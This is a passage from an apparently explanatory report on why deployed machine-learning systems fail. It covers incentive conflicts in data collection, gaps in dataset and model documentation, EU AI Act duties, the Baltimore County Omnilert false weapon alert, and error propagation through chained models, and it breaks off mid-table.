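The clearest measured gain from outside expertise came when the manufacturer of the care-management algorithm worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to change what the algorithm predicted, which reduced its bias. Epic also changed its model's target, from billing codes to a clinical definition, and the second version is much better. But Epic changed the type of model and added local tuning too, so the improvement can't be credited to medical knowledge alone. The eight language services that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied also relied heavily on people who knew the field.

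None of these studies compared similar projects with and without experts, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The evidence is better for giving experts a say in the target and the labels than for consulting them in general. Experts also have to be involved early. Singh and colleagues at Michigan knew that billing codes are a poor guide to sepsis, but Epic had developed its model with data from three other health care organisations. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the Michigan team published its test.

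## How do conflicting incentives damage a system?

Incentives here are people's pay, prestige and targets, not the reward signal that some training methods use. A nurse who knows what a good retinal photograph looks like may still take a poor one if thirty patients are waiting and she gets no credit for spending an extra minute. Similar conflicts arise between teams in the same company, and between companies that sell a system and the customers who rely on it.

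### Developers and data collectors

Most of the developers interviewed for the 2021 study had to collect new data, and many had small budgets for it. They often gave the work to nurses, patrollers or farmers who already had full-time jobs, and did not pay them adequately for it. A startup founder in India told Sambasivan and colleagues about a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the data. The worker collected good data at first, but lost motivation when the salary did not rise. Senior managers at partner organisations often gained joint publications or media attention from these projects, while frontline workers did not.

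Another Indian healthcare team needed recordings of at least ten minutes. Doctors did not want to run the test for that long, and 25 to 30% of the recordings were too short to analyse. If doctors cut the test short more often for very ill patients or at busy times, the usable recordings would also under-represent those cases.

The doctors may still have made the right choice for their patients. As another developer in the study said, patients are worse off when a clinician enters data instead of paying attention to them.

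It is less certain that incentives caused some of the other bad data. Field staff forgot to reset the GPS app, so it recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes. A wildlife model received only one position for every twelve it needed, which made it useless. People with no stake in the data have little reason to check a setting, but simple forgetfulness would have had the same result.

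Paying for data did not reliably solve the problem. In a few cases, field workers made up entries, some when they were unpaid for the task and others when they were paid per entry. High payments sometimes led collectors to over-sample, which skewed the data. For example, if a project pays well for each photograph of a diseased plant, collectors can earn money fastest by photographing the same few plants from many angles. A model might then be trained on 1,000 photographs that show only 20 diseased plants.

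### Why paying for quantity can reduce quality

Suppose a project pays a collector 10 per record, and the collector works for four hours. A careful record takes 10 minutes and a careless one takes 4.

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Records in four hours | 24 | 60 |
| Pay | 240 | 600 |

The careless collector earns two and a half times as much as the careful one. A manager who sees only the number of records will think the careless collector is the better worker.

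Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, such as completing records, and one it can't, such as taking care over them. More effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the worker. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus.

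In the simplest version, the worker cares only about how much effort they spend in total, so on a fixed wage they are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. But if the employer pays extra for quantity, the worker puts all their effort into quantity. If records are worthless without some care, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure quantity well.

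In a less extreme version, the worker keeps putting some effort into both tasks. The best rate of pay for the measured one is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

scaled down if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes uncertain pay. B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on quantity, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on care. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the worker's costs and equals the care that the worker gives up for each extra unit of effort on quantity. Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 20 and the worker gives up half a unit of care. The formula then gives 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0, so the employer should pay nothing extra for quantity.

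The health worker in India shows the limits of a fixed wage, which doesn't reward haste but also gives people no reason to do more than they are already willing to do. Someone with other duties may neglect the data first.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the model's main prediction on 126 workers at five Chinese factories that made devices such as clocks and alarms. The factories' own light inspections did not identify who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly traced faulty items to individual workers, then offered workers a bonus for quantity worth about 40% of their base pay. Output rose by 16.2%, and the defect rate rose by 72.4%.

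The effect came mainly from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned piece rates (a payment for each item) increased their output by only 3.7%, and their defect rate did not change significantly. The journal version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), also found a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers.

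Earlier tests of the theory had given mixed results. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because employers in many of those studies could observe quality even if they did not pay for it. Two of the researchers had previously run an experiment at one of the same factories, using tasks whose quality managers could see, and found no sign that a quantity bonus reduced quality. The tasks were different, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that much of the problem comes from managers being unable to observe quality.

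Careless work may do more harm in a dataset than in a factory. If 2% of items were defective before the bonus, 980 out of 1,000 were good. If output and the defect rate then rose by the factory averages, there would be 1,162 items, about 1,122 of them good, so the factory might still benefit. It can also throw away a broken clock when a customer returns it, but developers often don't know which records are bad, so they train the model on all of them.

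Spot checks can discourage careless work, but they need to be frequent or come with heavy penalties. In the example with the collector, if a supervisor refused to pay for any careless record found in a check, the supervisor would have to check 60% of the records before careful work paid as well as careless work. With checks on only 10% of records, the supervisor would also have to fine the collector 50 for each careless record found. With checks on 5%, the fine would have to be 110, nearly half of what a careful collector earns in the four hours. Fines that large would be hard to justify if a supervisor could mistake an honest error for carelessness.

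*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. A quality expert at a company that labels images for self-driving cars said that the share of labels people checked by hand fell from 10% to 5%. The paper attributes such cuts to tight budgets and deadlines. Other participants said that annotators, the people who label the images, skipped edge cases to meet quotas. Edge cases are rare or ambiguous scenes, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, which take longer to label but may count no more towards a quota than an empty road.

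The missing labels can make a model look better than it is. If annotators skip the same kinds of scene when they label the test images, the score won't include the cases on which the model is most likely to fail. One participant estimated that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. Another said that saving a few days on annotation had led to months of debugging. These are individual estimates, and the researchers did not measure how any car performed.

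Some of the problems these interviewees described would remain even with better pay. A second paper based on the same interviews, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), reports that annotators repeated mistakes because nobody gave them feedback, and that some did not know what their labels were for. An annotator who doesn't know whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian may get the label wrong however much time and money the company provides.

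### Teams within a company

Suppose one team builds an eye-screening model and is judged on whether it detects 90% of diseased eyes in stored photographs. A second team builds the product around the model and has to deliver it by 1 June. Clinics have slow internet connections, so the product team compresses the photographs before upload. The compression removes some of the smallest signs of disease, and the system now misses 30 of every 100 diseased eyes instead of 10. Both teams have still met their targets. A test of the whole system would have revealed the problem, but neither team had to run one.

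The numbers are invented, but *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports that similar gaps in testing were common in interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Of the practitioners, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine mainly on ordinary software. Model teams frequently said that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model evaluated for accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either, and at most tried it out informally. Some companies passed the testing to a separate quality team that had no experience with machine learning.

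Model teams were also asked mainly for accuracy. Their instructions often covered data security and privacy but seldom speed, memory use or fairness, so most teams did not feel responsible for testing those. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, the automatic records of how a deployed system behaves. The product or operations team owned these records, and the model team could not always see them.

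Nahar and Lewis asked about responsibilities and did not study bonuses or promotions. They found that in some organisations nobody was responsible for testing the whole system, but their findings can't show that people neglected this testing because their targets rewarded other work. Inexperience is another possible reason, as some participants did not know that a deployed model needed monitoring.

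The evidence about incentives is more direct when one team needs data from another. A participant in the same study asked the company's data warehouse team for data and found it "really hard to get resources", because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) describes the same conflict, based on an analysis of 73 talks and discussions that a professional community recorded between April 2020 and May 2022, mostly with people in leading positions.

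The team that produces the data often has to do extra work to supply it and gets nothing in return. Meeting a request may even hurt the team's results on the measures its managers use to judge it. Suppose a factory's maintenance team has to keep its machines running, and a model team asks it to stop them once a week to calibrate the sensors. The maintenance team can improve its own results by refusing. A maintenance team that doesn't know a model depends on the sensors may also change how they report temperature without telling anyone. Mailach and Siegmund found that such unannounced changes could cause false predictions that were very hard to trace.

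More recent interviews suggest that incentives explain only some of these problems. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at one semiconductor company for *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026). They identified 16 difficulties, of which participants mentioned unclear roles most often. One process engineer described integration work that people expected to take 100 hours but that took about two after a direct conversation about what each department needed and could deliver.

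A conversation can quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it isn't enough when one side loses by helping the other. The same company also had a problem that looks more like this kind of conflict of incentives. One data scientist had enough project work for several full-time people, and teams in that position produced many proofs of concept (early demonstrations that an idea can work) to meet as many requests as possible, which left less time to develop each one in depth. Azamnouri and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting systems failed more often.

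### Vendors and customers

A vendor has to persuade customers before a sale, but many faults appear only afterwards. Some developers told Sambasivan and colleagues that time to market, profit margins and competition made them rush. Sometimes they inflated a model's measured accuracy to deploy it sooner. Participants from three of the organisations that Nahar and Lewis studied said teams had deployed substandard models when they ran out of time. Another participant remembered a project manager who wanted to claim that a product gave no false positives, although the model team knew this was unrealistic.

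These are first-hand accounts of people's motives, but the speakers are anonymous and the products unnamed, so outsiders can't check what happened to users. When companies are named, the product and its results are usually on record, but the motive is uncertain.

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. In 2022, BBC News reported on a test of the scanner by an American sports-security centre. According to the full test report, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, but the public version left this out. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers. A wish to protect sales could also explain the omission, but the BBC did not prove that motive.

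In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons. It cited an October 2022 stabbing in which a student was attacked with a knife that had got past a school's scanner. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. These contracts generally lasted several years, so a school disappointed with the scanners could not easily stop paying for them.

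Hospitals can face a similar problem when they buy clinical software. Pieces Technologies advertised a severe error rate of less than 1 in 100,000 for a system it sold to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. The Texas attorney general concluded that figures like this were probably inaccurate, and reached a settlement with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

A hospital could hardly have checked the advertised rate itself. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. A trial on 500 patients would probably find no severe errors even if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the advertised limit.

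Both official cases concern what a company told its customers. Neither established that pressure to sell had changed how the company tested its product, although a vendor clearly benefits from figures that make its product look good. Outside tests of Epic's prediction tools have generally found worse results than Epic's own tests. Epic's commercial interest in good results could explain the gap, but so could differences in hospitals' patients and records, since even an honest test at one hospital can give a score that is too high for another.

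### Making good work visible and worth doing

The simplest remedy is to show collectors the quality of their data while they can still improve it. One healthcare developer in India gave field partners real-time indicators of data quality and told Sambasivan and colleagues that quality rose. The developer gave no figures, but the idea fits the factory experiments, in which quality suffered when managers could not see it. For a recording that has to last ten minutes, the indicator could be a timer on the screen, but one that detects wrong diagnoses would be harder to build.

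Developers can also explain why the data matter. The team with the short recordings explained to the doctors why it needed full-length ones, but Sambasivan and colleagues do not report whether the share of short recordings fell. They found that projects rarely trained field partners in data collection. They also propose sharing the rewards, for example through joint publications. Joint publications might suit a doctor with an academic career, but they would probably do little for a health worker who earns 3,000 rupees a month.

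One participant in the study of image labelling suggested paying bonuses for quality instead of speed, but Saeeda and colleagues did not test this. Such a bonus requires a measure of quality, and the obvious one is how often annotators agree. If five people label a street scene and only one notices a pedestrian in the shadows, a bonus for agreement penalises the one who was right. The company would need an expert to review disagreements, which would reduce the savings from using cheaper annotators.

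Model teams can avoid some conflicts by hiring people whose main job is to collect or label data. Nahar and Lewis found that teams that could do this were noticeably more satisfied than those that had to accept whatever another department gave them. But satisfaction doesn't measure data quality. Hiring a company doesn't guarantee consistent labels either, as one participant found after giving several labelling companies the same unclear instructions and getting widely different answers.

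Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests putting easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker ones. A project could pay one person per record and another a fixed salary to check the records. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Taking a sharp photograph, for example, can't be left to the checker, who can only notice the blur afterwards.

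The model also implies that each task should be the responsibility of one person. This makes sense for the whole-system tests that several organisations in Nahar and Lewis's study did not plan. A tester with a fixed salary and no launch target would have less reason to overlook a problem. But the tester would also need the authority to delay a release, or the product team could still put its deadline first.

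## What is lost when data and models pass between organisations?

Even when everyone wants a project to succeed, people can spoil data for one another by leaving out facts that seem too obvious to write down. A nurse knows which camera her clinic uses, and a technician knows that a sensor was off on Tuesday, but a developer in another organisation who receives their files a year later knows neither unless somebody recorded it. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that they needed metadata on equipment, origin, weather, time and the collection process to judge whether data suited their purpose. Those who lacked it usually had to discard the data.

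### What the recipient needs to know

Throwing data away is expensive, but at least the developer knows about the problem. It can be worse if the data look normal and mean something other than what the developer assumes:

| Missing fact | Example of the resulting error |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Sick patients' photographs come from a different camera, and the model learns to recognise the camera |
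| Settings | A tracker records an animal's position every hour, the developer assumes every five minutes, and the animal's speed comes out 12 times too high |
| Place | One file has "Lagos" and another "Lagos State", and a program that matches records by place name treats them as different places |
| Time | Two instruments' clocks disagree, so the developer pairs readings from different moments |
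| Units | An angle of 1.5 is tiny in degrees but nearly a right angle in radians |
| Exclusions | Somebody removed the blurred photographs, so the test score is too high for a clinic that takes blurred ones |
| Later changes | A supplier gives a column a new meaning in March, and the developer treats all the rows alike |

Blanks in a dataset also need to be explained. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, give the example of a missing zero in a medical dataset, which could be a healthy measurement or a data-entry mistake. If staff leave the field blank for healthy patients and a developer deletes every incomplete row, the healthy patients disappear from the data.

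One American robotics developer in the 2021 study lost four months of medical data because metadata were missing and collaborators had changed the schema without understanding the context. A schema is the agreed layout of a dataset, including what each column contains. The study doesn't describe the change, but even a switch of units could cause such a loss. If collaborators start recording a robot's joint angles in radians instead of degrees and note the date, a developer can convert the later files in minutes. Without the date, a value of 1.5 could mean 1.5 degrees or 86 degrees, both plausible angles for a robot's joint. An undocumented assumption about a database query similarly contributed to an outage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, in November 2025.

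A clean-energy developer had to guess the timestamps on data from a power plant, and they turned out not to match the satellite data. The developer told Sambasivan and colleagues that such errors are very hard to detect "when you don't own the sensors". Suppose the plant is solar, its output rises and falls smoothly between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the developer pairs each satellite image with the output from an hour later:

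| Time of satellite image | True output (% of peak) | Output paired with the image |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 71 | 87 |
| Noon | 100 | 97 |
| 3 p.m. | 71 | 50 |

The model will overestimate output every morning and underestimate it every afternoon. At noon the error is too small to notice, and the total for the day is exactly right. A held-out test won't reveal the mistake because the test records contain the same mismatch as the training records.

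Missing metadata can also prevent developers from using a model somewhere else. A researcher in India who compared medical signals from American and Indian hospitals said that the lack of metadata mattered more than the quality of the data. An Indian developer working on criminal justice found that the data varied with the season, so the team had to reject every record that lacked a collection date. Discarding incomplete records can itself skew a dataset, for example if only well-staffed offices write down the date.

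Two aquaculture developers prepared better. They had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so they wrote a data management plan in advance and took detailed field notes. When they later diagnosed a fault in the data, they saved a large part of the dataset because of a note of when someone had taken a lunch break. Sambasivan and colleagues don't explain how. The note may have let the developers match a strange stretch of readings to a time when nobody was tending the equipment, and keep the rest.

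### Datasheets and model cards

A standard form can prompt people to record the more predictable facts, though few would think to record a lunch break. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains and what is missing, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. They also describe suitable and unsuitable uses, the terms of distribution, and who will maintain the dataset and announce corrections. Most of the facts in the first table above would have an obvious place in a datasheet.

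Mitchell and colleagues had proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gives the model's version, intended uses and unsuitable uses. The model's developers list factors that might affect performance, such as groups of people, instruments and surroundings, and report test results separately for each. The card also covers the choice of metrics and thresholds, the training and test data, ethical considerations and any other warnings.

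For an eye-screening model, a useful model card would list the cameras used in testing and give the share of photographs the model rejected, with separate figures for older patients. A clinic could then compare the test conditions with its own before installing the model. But developers can report results only for conditions they have tested, and they may not know that a clinic's lighting matters until someone tries the model there.

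### What developers fill in

Developers who share models often leave out the information that later users most need. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang et al., 2024) examined documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Fewer than half of the models had a model card, a document describing the model, although those with one accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a filled-in section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation.

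Popular datasets have much more complete documentation than obscure ones. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. Recordings from one hospital or one stretch of ocean will seldom be popular, so the kind of data that many physical systems depend on may be among the worst documented. These counts also don't show whether the completed sections are accurate.

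Licences are easier to check because an auditor can compare the licence on a hosting site with the one the creators chose. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data come from, did this for more than 1,800 text datasets. In *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre and colleagues report that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A wrong licence doesn't make a model less accurate, but a company may have to withdraw the model if it had no right to use the data. The audit also shows that even short, standard metadata becomes unreliable when people copy it from site to site.

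Large companies also leave gaps in what they disclose about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies and found an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

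### Do better documents prevent failures?

These audits measure disclosure, so a company that disclosed enough about how it built its model could score 100 on the index while selling a model that fails in the rain.

Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards, perhaps because more people found the models useful or because the cards made them look more trustworthy. The researchers did not measure whether people made fewer mistakes when using the models.

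Boyd (2021) came closer to testing the benefit in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while building a model. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This suggests that engineers will use a good document if they have one. But the group was small, the engineers knew that a researcher was listening, and engineers who notice a problem may not fix it. None of these studies counted failures after deployment.

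Documenting a fact doesn't help people who already know it but don't see why it matters. Optum's designers knew that their algorithm predicted spending, so recording this in its documentation would have changed nothing unless a reader also saw why spending is a poor guide to need. Documents probably help most with simple facts that nobody could guess, such as the date when the units changed.

Software can also easily check some of those facts. A program could compare each new file with the agreed schema and reject any file with a renamed column or a missing unit. In the robotics project, such a check might have caught the change on the first day. It would not catch a switch from degrees to radians if the column's name stayed the same and the values still looked plausible. In Wang and colleagues' survey of European practitioners, automated data validation was the feature that respondents requested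 most often.

### What European practitioners report

Their survey covered 185 people in 24 EU countries who worked on machine-learning products. Of these, 76 (41%) named a lack of documentation as a problem, second only to the 80 (43%) who named missing critical values. The confidence intervals, 34% to 48% and 36% to 50%, overlap so much that another sample could easily reverse the order. About two thirds of respondents said the effect on a model's performance motivated them to fix data problems. Documentation does little to improve a test score, which may be one reason people neglect it.

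Respondents who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 areas of personal-data regulation, compared with 1.9 among those who did not. They also felt responsible for more areas (2.4 against 1.3). They may have learned this from the lawyers, or the difference may reflect their field, since people in heavily regulated fields such as healthcare knew more of these areas and may also be more likely to have access to lawyers. The respondents were recruited through professional networks from November 2024 onwards, and the researchers did not examine the quality of anyone's data.

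Interviews by the same research group help explain why documents fail. Participants told Wang and Groth that notes in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis contradicted one another, and that teams often noticed only during an audit. People usually wrote the documents after the work was done, and they soon fell out of date. Version-tracking software recorded what had changed but not why. One participant in finance spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language.

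Responsibility was also unclear. One practitioner recalled expecting the legal department to review certain procedures, but "Legal thought we were controlling it." The researchers asked what participants would do with a promising outside dataset whose origin was unclear. Several said they would block it until someone had settled the legal questions, but one might run experiments "just to see if it helps", and success would give the team a reason to stop asking where the data came from.

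### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of this documentation for high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software and some safety components in products. Article 10 requires developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the data are assumed to measure. They must also consider where and in what setting people will use the system. For the clean-energy model trained on satellite data from the wrong region, this would have included the local clouds and terrain.

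Article 11 requires the developer to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Under Article 13, the developer must also give instructions to the organisation that uses the system, covering the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Under Article 25, the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply.

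The supplier rule has a large exception for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A developer who downloads a small free image classifier may have no agreement with its creators and so must rely on what they wrote on the model card. Cars are also largely outside these articles because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-approval law.

These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. It is therefore too early to tell whether the high-risk rules will reduce failures, and they could also produce more long reports that few people read. Since 2 August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to provide documentation to the companies that build on those models.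 The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

### Why responsibility thins along a supply chain

If data or a model passes through five handovers, and each one preserves 90% of the remaining facts that the final user needs, only 59% of those facts reach the user (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It is hard to blame any one organisation for the loss, because each passed on nearly everything it received.

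*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a related problem in systems that several companies run together, where each company can usually see and control only its own part. The paper uses "cascade" for the combined effect of these parts on one another, a broader meaning than "data cascades" has in the 2021 study.

In one example, an employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response based on that classification. The employee's passing stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, but the classifier's maker didn't choose the messages, and the language model's maker didn't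 choose the classifier.

Audits can miss this. Auditors who test the language model alone never see the other company's classification, and those who test only the finished chatbot may find the overreaction but not its cause. Publishing the language model's internals helps auditors examine only the model, since the database and the classifier can remain hidden. Neumann and Singh focus on language models and present an argument without measurements, so they can't show how often such failures happen. But the handling of a school security alert in Maryland shows that the problem also occurs outside chatbots.

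### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after a camera system flagged a possible firearm. Reviewers had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The school district had introduced the system, made by Omnilert, in 2023. Its software examines images from the schools' existing cameras. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff review flagged images before forwarding them to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that district safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

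The district's timeline, combined with findings by Maryland's inspector general for education that The Baltimore Banner reported, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert | It went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative reviewed the images and cancelled the alert | The reviewers knew there was no threat, but the principal did not notice the cancellation |
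| 7:17 p.m. | The principal contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours | The principal believed the alert was still active |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived | The officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The report that reached the arriving officer left out the most important fact about the alert, that it had been cancelled. A police representative had helped to cancel it, so somebody connected with the department knew at 7:06 that there was no threat. But the warning came back to the police through the principal and the school's officer.

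The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that enlarging the image on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had already cleared the grounds. The students' lawsuit alleges that the principal also sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. A screenshot would have shown the camera's image but would not have updated when reviewers changed the alert's status.

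Police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that the empty packet was all they found. The inspector general concluded that the movement, position and angle of the student's hand had contributed to the software's reaction, as had the packet and an object that reflected light.

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm. Based on the district's records, the odds appear much lower for such alerts in general. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects required police notification. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved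 a closer look, so not all were mistakes. Even so, human reviewers make most of the decisions about which alerts matter, and a principal who misses their decision sees only a warning about an object that is usually harmless. A principal also has good reason not to wait, because people could die during a delay of a few minutes if the gun is real.

The inspector general's investigators couldn't verify the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person before activating the system, because the district supplied no attendance logs. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, which investigators considered potentially dangerous.

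Investigators found no racial bias, partly because the software does not consider race. The Black student's grandfather disputes this conclusion. Leaving out race doesn't guarantee equal error rates, so a stronger test would compare how often the system wrongly flags students of different races.

Omnilert said its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The district defended the initial alert process but acknowledged problems with the cancellation. Both statements can be true, since the harm came from what happened between the cancellation and the police response. In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students want a court to bar the county from using the system until it has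 adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet decided who was responsible.

In a second lawsuit, a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school alleges that Omnilert's system missed the gun and that the company had not adequately told its customers how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection. Developers are supposed to report such conditions in a model card. The allegations are unproven, and even a clear warning would have helped only if the school had then moved its cameras or relied less on the system.

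In Baltimore County, the inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. The app would show everyone the alert in the same format, but a principal could still telephone an officer without checking the app. A police dispatcher who could look up the alert's current status might catch that mistake before sending anyone.

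## How does a fault in one component spread to others?

Most software components accept whatever the previous one sends, whereas the principal in Baltimore County could have asked whether the alert was still active. Suppose a self-driving car handles each scene in five steps: it detects an object, classifies it, tracks it, predicts its path and plans the car's own movement. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵ = 0.951). About one scene in 20 therefore has an error in at least one step, even though each step looks reliable on its own.

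A chain of five steps that each succeed 99% of the time would succeed 95.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but that is a poor assumption. If the same dark, wet scenes cause all five steps to fail, the errors overlap and the chain does better than 95.1%. The chain can also do much worse, because engineers measure each step's 99% with a particular version of the previous step and often tune the later steps to that version's mistakes. Changing one step can therefore make later steps less accurate.

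Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop, and its distance model underestimates every distance by 10%. Engineers find by trial that the car stops in the right place if it brakes when the estimated distance is 27 metres, so they use that setting. Another team then corrects the distance model but leaves the braking setting unchanged. The car now brakes when it really is 27 metres away, so it stops three metres too far forward and can hit the obstacle ahead.

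### Entanglement

Drawing on their experience as engineers at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call this problem entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". The weight that a model gives to one feature depends on all the others, so a change in one input can alter how a retrained model uses the rest. Changes in the training data or the learning settings can have the same effect. In ordinary software, a programmer can often rewrite one module safely as long as it still meets its specification, but engineers tend to use machine learning where they can't write such a specification.

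Even when a system takes a majority vote among several models, improving one model can make the result worse if its remaining mistakes overlap with another's. Suppose three models each misclassify 10 out of 100 images, and no two misclassify the same image. The majority is then right every time. If a developer replaces the first model with one that makes only six mistakes, but the second model also gets those six images wrong, the majority is now wrong six times.

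Developers can add to the entanglement by stacking models. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, and developers train a second model to correct the first model's scores for that camera. A third model then corrects the second's scores for older patients. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. Any improvement to the first model now makes both corrections less accurate, and eventually nobody can improve one model without making the system worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving the original model enough information to distinguish the cameras and age groups, or building a separate model.

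Other systems may also depend on a model without its developers' knowledge. If an eye-screening model writes its scores to a shared log, a scheduling program might start using them to give early appointments to patients who score above 0.5. If the model's developers later recalibrate it so that patients who scored 0.6 now score 0.4, those patients lose their early appointments, and the developers have no reason to look for the problem. Sculley and colleagues call such programs undeclared consumers and recommend restricting access to a model's outputs, because engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal.

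Two systems can affect each other through a hidden feedback loop, even when their software isn't connected. In one of the paper's examples, two investment companies each run a model that predicts share prices. A bug in one model changes what its owner buys, which changes the prices that the other model responds to. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences its own future training data, as a poaching model does when it determines where patrols look for attacks.

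The paper explains these mechanisms clearly but doesn't measure how often they cause damage, and its examples come mostly from online services.

### A better model in a worse system

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) measured one such case in a system like those in self-driving cars. Retraining the later steps would fix the braking example above, so they asked whether improving one model can make the system worse even after developers retrain everything that depends on it.

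One system took pictures from two cameras side by side. A first model estimated the disparity of each point, meaning how far the point shifts between the left and right pictures. Software converted the disparities into a three-dimensional map, and separate models used the map to find cars and pedestrians. Researchers then trained the first model differently, which reduced its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors on its new output.

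They tried two designs of detector and scored each by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Higher is better:

| Detector | Old disparity model | Improved disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
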